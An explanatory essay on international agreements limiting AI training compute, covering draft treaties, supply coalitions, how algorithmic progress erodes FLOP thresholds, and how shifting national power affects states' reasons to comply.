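# How international agreements on AI compute can survive, decay or be replaced when their founding assumptions change

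## What AI compute agreements are and what they take for granted

An international agreement on AI compute is an arrangement between states about the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run advanced AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. States can agree to cap how much compute goes into training a model, to coordinate who may buy the chips, or to build and share the machines. All such agreements have founding assumptions, which are conditions that the parties took to be true when they agreed and on which the agreement's effect or appeal depends. Arms treaties have lasted fifteen years or more, and AI technology changes much faster than that, so a drafter should expect some of the founding assumptions to fail while the agreement is still in force.

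### Why compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and carry across a border undetected. Compute depends on chips, which are expensive physical objects that use electricity and give off heat. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase it takes from earlier work on the subject.

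Few firms can make AI chips or the machines and memory they require, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors who could monitor a few dozen buildings would see nearly every new AI chip in the world.

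Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, as Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

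Most people who want to limit AI would prefer to limit what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so they limit an input, training compute, instead. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule bans a run, requires that it be monitored or attaches duties to it.

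Chips differ in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by the chips' combined speed gives the time the run takes. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, and at half their theoretical output deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and one of 10^24 FLOP takes two years.

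### Three kinds of agreement, and which of them exist

A training cap limits the size of training runs or attaches conditions to large ones. As of December 2026, no international agreement of this kind is in force. The closest law is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it regulates only the EU's own market. In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). There are many proposals for agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes one of them, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

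In a supply coalition, states coordinate who may buy AI chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them. The United States leads one such coalition, Pax Silica. Ten participants signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies on 15 November 2026, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) contains the text. As late as June, the coalition rested on declarations of principle, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

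Shared computing facilities are machines that several states pay for and use together. European governments already do this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for researchers across its member states. The joint laboratories in the treaty literature are still only proposals. Scholefield and colleagues review several, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would develop models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop those above 10^24. Both designs cap the size of training runs that states can do at home and exempt the shared facility, where states can do larger runs together.

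An agreement can also combine a cap with a supply coalition. A cap that binds only its members achieves little if outsiders can buy chips freely, so the Scher draft sets refusal as the default when a party wants to sell AI chips to a state outside the agreement. States that sign it therefore also take on the assumptions of a supply coalition.

### Two proposed caps as reference designs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose staff expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Their November 2025 draft is a full treaty text, with articles, definitions and commentary, intended to stop the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades.

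The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Existing models have a separate rule, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of them had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and the weights of many were public. Further training of such a model may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

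Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Smaller sets may stay outside as long as nobody networks them together or moves them to avoid monitoring. The limit applies to each cluster, not to a country's total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. Monitors track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

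An Executive Council runs the coalition. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. Either member can veto decisions by the technical body under the council, including changes to the thresholds.

The draft also restricts research into AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues know that this is controversial and say they would rather do without it. They include it because AI becomes more capable through better algorithms as well as more compute, and a limit on compute alone would not stop algorithms from improving.

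Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, including the threshold of 10^24. That is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on this threshold, the most important number in the treaty. Among the four proposals with a ban that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the ban starts at 10^24 in one, at 10^25 in another and at 10^27 in two.

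This treaty is easy to confuse with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by the institute's leaders. That text has the same FLOP limits but gives them to an international agency under a 15-seat council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, the other ten are elective, and most decisions need only a majority. Anyone who quotes "the MIRI treaty" on voting rules should check which version they are using.

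The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, works differently. Its threshold triggers duties and prohibits nothing by itself. It also contains no FLOP figure. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that several states have set up to test models, would set the threshold, revise it, decide how to calculate it, and add other metrics if compute alone proved too crude. Above the threshold:

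- developers submit their models to evaluations and adversarial testing during development, at intervals that the institutes approve, and public evaluators get access to the model's inner workings;
- accredited auditors, who may be private, check the developer's information security, risk management and safety culture;
- the institutes may demand a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level;
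- if the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states must make sure that development pauses.

Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and it does not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective. But the treaty gives the institutes a central role, and when the paper was written China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

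If the threshold is set too low, the Scher draft forbids harmless models, while the conditional treaty requires some unnecessary audits. If it is set too high, dangerous models fall below the threshold in both designs. The conditional treaty then doesn't audit them, while the Scher draft still restricts research and has inspectors for runs above 10^22.

### The founding assumptions

| Founding assumption | Which agreements depend on it | What would show it to be false |
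|---|---|---|
| Capability tracks training compute | Training caps above all. Coalitions and shared facilities also lose value if compute matters less | A model trained below the threshold matches the models that the parties wanted to stop or audit when they signed |
| Dangerous runs need large clusters | Training caps; supply coalitions, because small smuggled quantities then start to matter | Someone trains a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, or on scattered machines with ordinary internet links |
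| Chip supply stays concentrated | Supply coalitions above all; caps that track new chips | An outside state mass-produces competitive AI chips without the present makers of lithography machines, logic and memory |
| The leading states stay the same | Caps with named powers in charge; coalitions; shared facilities, since a member that can afford a bigger machine alone has less reason to share | A developer in a state without a seat, or outside the agreement, reaches the frontier |
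| The parties still fear the same risk | All three kinds, though the fear differs | A party's officials stop naming the danger and describe the limit as a handicap |
| Monitoring stays affordable | Training caps | Inspectors need more sites, staff or intrusion every year for the same assurance, and a party balks |

The most important assumption is the link between capability and training compute, which is an empirical regularity, not a law of nature. Scher and colleagues acknowledge its weak points. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate they use. Some recent gains come from compute that a model uses while answering, which a limit on training does not restrict. A new paradigm might need far fewer chips. They think their agreement would suffice if states adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate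 if states wait.

It matters whether dangerous runs need large clusters, because those are the ones outsiders can find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a size that draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling plant. A facility of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller facilities.

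At the speed per chip in the calculation above, 10,000 H100-equivalents pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and the shipping container passes it in under four months. The 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27. A 10^27 ban could therefore rely heavily on satellites today, whereas a 10^24 ban has to rely on declarations, sales records, domestic police and informants. The lower threshold leaves a margin for better algorithms but makes violations much harder to find.

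Concentrated supply looks like the safest assumption in the table for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and that if tracking catches every new chip, the search for hidden clusters is needed only at the start of the agreement. Scher and colleagues note, however, that China has an emerging supply chain of its own and already makes some notable AI chips.

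The design of the institutions reflects an assumption about which states lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A two-member council suits those conditions, but a third state that reached the frontier would have good reason to ask for a seat, and either founder could refuse. The 15-seat council in the companion draft depends less on today's ranking, but the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

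There is little evidence of a shared fear of AI. The preamble of the Scher draft opens with alarm at the prospect of "the deaths of all people", but the US and Chinese governments' public statements are milder. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government could sincerely hold both positions and still want to train the world's largest model.

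States form supply coalitions out of a different worry, which is dependence on a rival. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, as saying in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A state could belong to the coalition for many years without considering superintelligence, so a thriving coalition is no evidence of support for a cap.

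Gan formalises the assumption that monitoring is affordable in a model of a pause between a leading country and a follower, both of which gain from restraint but are tempted to advance in secret. The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. In the worked example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out voluntary cooperation from the first day. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the result shows how sensitive such a bargain can be but does not predict how a real one would fare. The model also counts only resources, so it leaves out objections such as a defence ministry's dislike of having foreign inspectors in its data centres, which would make the condition harder to meet.

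The assumptions in the table can fail together. If better algorithms cut the compute that a dangerous model needs, three of them fail, because the old threshold stops tracking capability, small clusters become sufficient, and the number of places to inspect goes up. A drafter who treats the six assumptions as independent risks will overestimate the chance that most of them hold.

### Two senses of durability

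A durable agreement may be one that remains legally in force or one that still does what the parties wanted from it. Nuclear arms control, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit, has examples of both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991 for fifteen years. The Soviet Union collapsed within months, but Washington and Moscow kept limiting their arsenals and negotiated successor treaties. One of these, New START (2010), was days from expiring when the parties renewed it for five years in early 2021. It remained legally in force after Russia suspended its participation, alleging American non-compliance, but it had lost much of the cooperation it depended on.

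A compute cap can also lose its effect without any suspension or accusation. Suppose that some years after the treaty is signed, a developer uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that can do what the parties set the cap at 10^24 FLOP to prevent. The inspectors approve the run because it is legal. Every party is complying and the treaty remains in force. This is drift, in which a rule loses its effect because the world changes while the text does not.

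It is easy to check whether an agreement is still legally in force, because parties announce signatures, renewals and withdrawals. To check whether it still has an effect, the parties would have to record at signature what the best model trained within the limit can do, and repeat the same tests at intervals. Without that record, a party that later claims the cap has stopped working can't support the claim with evidence, and a party that prefers to leave the cap alone can simply disagree.

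## Work out how fast a compute limit loses its meaning

Before an agreement is signed, its drafters can estimate how long a compute limit will block the models that worry them. The answer depends on how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Published estimates range from a factor of about 2 to about 60 a year, so the same limit might last more than six years or only about one.

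### The formula

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor a each year. To go on stopping that capability, a limit that starts at T0 must come down after t years to

T(t) = T0 / a^t

Solving for t gives the time until a developer can reach the capability with some smaller amount of compute, T1:

t = log(T0 / T1) / log(a)

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires no permit below 10^22 FLOP, a level 100 times lower. At a = 3, a capability that needed 10^24 FLOP at signature needs only 10^22 after 4.2 years. At a = 6 this takes 2.6 years, and at a = 60 it takes 1.1. After that, a developer can legally train a model with that capability without telling an inspector.

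The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate to stay equally strict. At a = 3, the draft's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would have to fall to 5.3 after one year and to less than one after about 2.5 years. By then a single chip can do what sixteen could when the agreement was signed, so limiting how many chips people may connect no longer helps.

| a | What a limit of 10^24 FLOP must become after two years | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough | Years until the 16-chip limit falls below one chip |
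|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In the earlier calculation, sixteen H100s took two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At a = 3, the same chips would reach the same capability in eight months if they started one year after signature, and in about eighty days if they started two years after.

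A fixed limit also allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in their ban. A developer who starts with the methods used to train that model and stays within the ban could match it after a year and a half at a = 3, and after less than five months at a = 60.

A limit starts to decay when someone picks the number, which may be long before states sign the agreement. If states signed the Scher draft in December 2026, thirteen months after it appeared, they would need to set the ban at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a = 3, or about 8 × 10^22 for a = 10, to stop what 10^24 would have stopped when the draft appeared.

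Some thresholds ought to go up instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months, and cites experts who want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold meant to single out the largest current models has to rise as they grow, while one meant to exclude a fixed capability has to fall. The treaty text should state which purpose its threshold serves, or the parties will argue about the direction of the first revision as well as its size.

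### Where the estimates of a come from

The value of 3 goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A halving time of h months means a = 2^(12/h), so 8.4 months gives a factor of 2.7 a year, and the interval gives a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

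That study covers pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

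In December 2025 two new estimates appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a recipe but differ in training compute, and the growth rate of b comes from frontier models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The first two give yearly factors of 5 and 4, and the third gives 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50. At a factor of 1 the limit never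 decays, and at 50 the hundredfold margin in the Scher draft is gone in fourteen months.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, reached a higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. His best guess, which takes other research into account, is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

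A commenter on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, objected that the individual lines gave rates from 1.2× to more than 19,000× a year, and that two wastefully trained models drove the result. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×. The commenter then dropped the point about the two models and agreed that 3× was too low, but still thought the method unreliable. The commenter expected a roughly thirteenfold fall over the year to September 2026, while Scher expected a twentyfold one.

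Much of the gap between 6 and 60 comes from measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability after a model first shows it. Later developers know the capability is possible and can train on the first model's output. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure progress at the frontier, where nobody has such help, and left out models they knew had learned from stronger ones. Scher's method also ignores the compute a model uses while answering, which makes recent models seem to need less compute than they do.

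Later estimates still differ. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is a factor of about 10 a year once he counts post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, stays close to 3. It combines the training estimates with price data, in which the cost of getting a fixed score from open models falls by a factor of about 3 a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. Those prices reflect the cost of running a model, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast a limit on training loses its meaning.

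The right value for a treaty depends on whether any model already has the capability the parties want to exclude. If one does, the catch-up rate applies, and a drafter should plan on about 10 and check that the agreement still works at 20. If none does, a value nearer 3 is easier to defend, because the cap stops anyone from training the stronger model that others would learn from.

The parties can also measure a themselves if they keep the record of tests recommended in the previous section. For example, if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years after signature matches one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at signature, then a has been 3 over those two years.

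### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The formula assumes that better algorithms help a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining small models without one or more of the past decade's innovations. It also compared transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the earlier LSTM networks.

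They replace the single factor with a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old one with C FLOP. If f is constant, the formula above holds. If f grows with C, developers with large computers gain more than those with small ones, and a cluster below the treaty's limits falls behind.

Most innovations they tested gave the same small benefit at every scale they tried, but the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at one level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. They extrapolate that factor to 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute level of 2023. At that scale, all the innovations since 2012 together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total factor could be as low as 20, or about 1.3 per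 year.

At 1.3 times a year, a treaty that leaves small clusters alone would keep its hundredfold margin for more than fifteen years, but the small scale in these experiments is far below anything a treaty would regulate. One H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds. Sixteen of them, which the Scher draft leaves unmonitored, reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in nine days, and nearly all the historical gains were available at that scale. The finding is therefore reassuring only about future innovations whose gains appear above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody knows how many of those there will be.

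Dividing 3,360 by the 352 that came with the transformer leaves a factor of about 9.5 for 2017 to 2023, or 1.5 a year at constant compute. At that pace the hundredfold margin would last eleven years, which is also somewhat encouraging. But it's best to treat 1.5 as a floor, because it omits everything after 2023 and improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most progress.

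Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated a long way. They trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and projected the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. They report that the two innovations whose value depends on scale still account for most of the gains when the key exponent shifts by 25 per cent, but that the exact multipliers could be sensitive to that exponent.

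Measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In this work, the same sequence of models improves by 63 per cent a year against an LSTM and by nothing against an ordinary transformer. An agreement that refers to "the rate of algorithmic progress" therefore has to name its baseline, and the best methods known when it is signed are the obvious choice.

### Changes that a yearly rate misses

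Algorithmic progress often comes in steps, which a yearly rate averages out. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 compute levels, measured in logarithms, to the single switch from LSTMs to transformers. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the switch already cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77. Another step of that size would use up most of the margin between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP once other developers copied it. Negotiators cannot count on a warning, because an innovation whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in small experiments.

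Developers can also improve a model's answers without changing its training, by letting it work longer on each problem. Reasoning models do this after extra training that teaches them to use the time. Epoch AI reports one estimate that early versions gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. How much this matters for a training cap depends on how much the answers cost. Scher thinks the cost is usually small next to the budgets of people who would misuse a model, while his critic thinks it still matters for the hardest tasks that models can do today. A dangerous use that needs a great deal of computing needs a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. A model that becomes dangerous with a modest amount of computing would be harder for a treaty to control.

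Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher" model, reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Estimates of training compute usually include only the new model's run, and a threshold that does the same leaves out the much larger run that trained the teacher. Distillation doesn't by itself take a model past its teacher, so a cap that holds from the beginning limits what distillation can achieve. But the public models already trained above 10^24 FLOP will remain available as teachers under any cap.

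Training spread over many sites affects the cluster limit more than the FLOP threshold, because it removes the need to have the chips in one place but doesn't reduce the total compute a model needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect improvements in these methods to let many data centres act as one. They therefore recommend that inspectors track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. They also favour limits on data flow in and out of a group of chips, which could leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to join a shared training run. Their report assumes cooperative governments and physical access to the machines, and most of the mechanisms it describes still need years of development.

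The rate could also jump if AI systems take over AI research. In that case, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, software could improve so fast that limits on hardware no longer constrain it, and safeguards that had been adequate could quickly become insufficient. Ho expects automation to speed up progress but puts the chance of a five-order-of-magnitude improvement in a year at only about 15 per cent. An improvement that large would cut the compute needed for a capability from 10^24 to 10^19 FLOP, or from a data centre to a single chip running for about three hours. That chance is too high for a drafter to ignore, and no scheduled reduction of the threshold would keep up with such an improvement.

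### Which losses governments could undo

A government could later recover control after some of these changes but not after others. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. Barnett co-wrote the Scher draft and uses its design as his model of restraint. He calls an AI model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, help substantially to build another that could, or become either kind after modification.

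| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
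| Reversible | Subversion of hardware monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The top row is convincing about models. A trained model is a file, and Barnett points out that nobody can prove to another state that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and normal training already produces many copies on many chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. After a release, governments would therefore have to watch even the small clusters that a training cap can leave alone.

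Elsewhere the ratings mix up whether anyone can undo a change with whether governments can compensate for it. Barnett rates better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse and better methods for distributed training as merely difficult, but by either standard the two belong in the same row. Both are published knowledge, which no government can withdraw. Governments can also compensate for both. They can respond to distributed training with a smaller cluster limit, for instance, which may be what Barnett has in mind. They can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, until a consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

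The treatment of chips has a similar problem. Barnett writes that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible", but in his table he rates it only as "difficult" to reverse. Both ratings can be right in different cases. A government can buy back or seize chips if it knows who owns them, but it has much less chance of recovering a million chips that crossed several borders without records. A drafter who expects the latter should use the harsher rating.

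The third row is the most misleading when read alone. Barnett's table also shows which pathways can cause others, and three of the four reversible ones can lead to something irreversible. If states refuse verification for some years, or someone defeats the monitoring, a developer may train a dangerous model in the meantime. Without enforcement, research restrictions can fail, which lets algorithmic progress continue. The states may later accept inspectors or restore enforcement, but the model and the algorithms will still exist. It is therefore useful to ask how long a reversible failure can last before it causes an irreversible one.

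Barnett attaches no dates or probabilities to the pathways. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. That argument is reasonable for measures that demand little, such as keeping a register of chips, but weaker for more demanding ones, because uncertainty about a deadline doesn't help governments decide how much to give up to avoid missing it.

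### Whether to restrict research to slow the decay

A treaty can lower its threshold on a schedule, or it can try to reduce the rate *a*. In theory, reducing *a* has a large effect because the rate compounds. If restrictions on research brought *a* down from 6 to 2, the compute needed for the same capability would take 6.6 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, instead of 2.6. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

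Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is more practical than it sounds because few people can advance the frontier of AI. A government that recruited many of them into a secret programme would find it hard to hide their disappearance from ordinary work.

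Restrictions on efficiency research burden people who may have no interest in dangerous models. A method that makes a forbidden model cheaper to train usually does the same for permitted ones, so an inspector can't easily separate harmful efficiency research from useful work. Scher and colleagues call their restrictions narrow but expect that the list of restricted fields may grow. They also acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian government. A rule that has officials question scientists about their work adds to the risk of authoritarian government.

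Restrictions on algorithm research would also be hard to enforce. Researchers can move to a state that doesn't cooperate, and a government that refuses to open its military data centres is unlikely to open its classified laboratories. If much of the progress comes from better data, a ban on new algorithms leaves the companies that produce training data free to continue. Once AI systems can do the research, restrictions on human researchers lose most of their effect.

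Opponents of research restrictions can reply that a compute cap already slows research, so the more intrusive restrictions would add little benefit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same lesson from their experiments, and expect that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version mathematically. In its model, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stops growing if compute does.

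The reply is weaker than it seems for a cap at 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer's advantage was already a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the Scher ban and a thousandth of the level at which its permits begin, so nobody would have needed permission to discover the transformer. Such a cap would hold back only innovations whose value becomes clear in larger runs. Reasoning training may be one, since Ho thinks it would probably have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. The cap also applies to each run separately, so developers could still do a great many runs below it.

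Researchers would also adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that under a long constraint they might find algorithms that make better and better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Ho observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data.

A compute cap therefore probably lowers *a* somewhat, but there is no good evidence that the reduction is large enough to replace research restrictions. A drafter who wants a cap to hold for a decade needs either those restrictions or a threshold that keeps falling, and a falling threshold fails once it reaches hardware that ordinary people own. If the parties accept neither, they can still agree on a cap, but they should expect it to delay a given capability by only a few years.

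## Work out how shifts in relative power change the reasons to comply

A government complies with an agreement as long as its officials expect the country to do better inside it than outside. Their judgement depends on how strong the country is relative to the other parties, and on how strong they expect it to be in a few years. A change in either can therefore end a country's support for a compute cap, even if every party has complied and the threshold still blocks the models that worried them.

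### The commitment problem

War is so destructive that two governments in a dispute should nearly always be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his explanations is the commitment problem. A state that expects to be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will then gain by demanding better ones and no higher authority can hold it to its word. So its rival may prefer to fight now.

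In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 for all later ones. War costs B an amount c, and both states discount each later period by a factor δ. From the second period on, A will demand as much as B would rather give up than fight over. The most A can do for B beforehand is to let B have everything in the first period. Even that is not enough, and B attacks at once, if

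δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the parties save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake and the states are patient, B attacks when A's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d) in one period. For a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes, the limit is 25 percentage points. A larger rise need not lead to war if it is spread over many periods.

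In this account, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, even though it doesn't expect A to attack. Both states already know each other's strength and motives, so better monitoring can't solve a commitment problem. An inspector can confirm that a country is within the limits today but can't predict what it will demand in three years.

Powell's condition also covers other costly ways to secure a share while one still can, such as a coup. Under a compute agreement, the most likely of these is to leave and train at full speed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* goes further and argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. In 1914, German leaders took greater risks because they feared Russia's growing power, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. Similarly, an expected shift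 in power could make other disputes under a compute agreement, such as one over an inspection, harder to settle.

### The leader, the follower and the outsider

A leader that is losing its lead is in B's position. Suppose the United States signs a cap while it is ahead, on terms that reflect its lead. If American officials expect China to catch up, they will also expect it to ask for a higher threshold or lighter inspection, and they could put little trust in a Chinese promise not to ask. The best time for the leader to leave is while it still has a useful advantage, which may be long before the follower has caught up.

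A follower that is catching up has more reason to wait than the leader, because time improves its position. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will not go to war, yet Germany and Japan did so in the Second World War. In Fearon's model, a rising state benefits from its growth because it can demand more each time it bargains. During a pause, a follower's growing stock of chips adds nothing to its capability unless it cheats or renegotiates, so a treaty that rules out renegotiation removes much of its reason to wait.

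A country outside the agreement is not bound by the pause. If it is gaining chips, it narrows the gap while the members pause, even if they trust each other completely. At some point one of them will argue that the pause now mainly benefits a third country. The members could invite the outsider to join, but if it expects to be stronger next year, it has good reason to hold out for better terms.

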